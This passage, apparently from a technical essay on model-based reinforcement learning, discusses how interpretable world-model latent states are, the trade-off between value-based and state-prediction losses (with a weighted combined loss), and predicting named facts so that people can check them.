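Models trained to simulate the whole screen seem easier to interpret. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) studied two such models on Breakout and Pong and found that linear formulas could recover object positions and scores from their internal states. Shifting the internal states along the directions in these formulas changed the models' predictions accordingly, so the models were using this information.

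A readable latent state does not guarantee correct predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider showed this on the cart by adding noise to the true transitions. A decoder still recovered the state perfectly, but the planner's reward fell as the noise increased. An inspector therefore has to decode the predicted states and compare them with what actually happened.

### Predicting broadly and weighting what decisions use

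The obvious compromise is to train on both objectives:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight on predicting states. The two losses can conflict. In the earlier cart example, where the value loss favoured position 9 and squared error favoured position 7, position 9 has the lower combined loss only if $\lambda$ is below 2.25. Voelcker and colleagues show that, in a random environment, the best prediction of the average latent state is sure to have the right value only if the value is a linear function of the latent state, plus a constant. Training an encoder to make this true can be difficult.

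A badly designed value loss can be worse than none. When Yue and colleagues matched the value of the predicted state to the current estimate for the recorded action, the Atari score fell from 33.7% to 30.9%. They suspect that this loss conflicted with the one that trains the policy. Guei and colleagues found that putting too much weight on reconstruction also sometimes caused spikes in the decoder's loss, which seriously harmed play.

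The compromise also protects future tasks only if the state-prediction loss covers the features they need. Predicting the next latent state, as EfficientZero does, might not preserve colour, because an encoder that discards colour leaves less to predict. Reconstructing the image penalises discarding colour, but it also makes the model use capacity on every other visible detail.

Balloch describes a middle course, in which the world model also predicts a list of named facts, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. On a dataset of robot tasks, these predictions were correct 91.9% of the time on average. A person can check each fact directly. Including a block's colour would take only one more entry, but someone would have to anticipate that a later task will need it.
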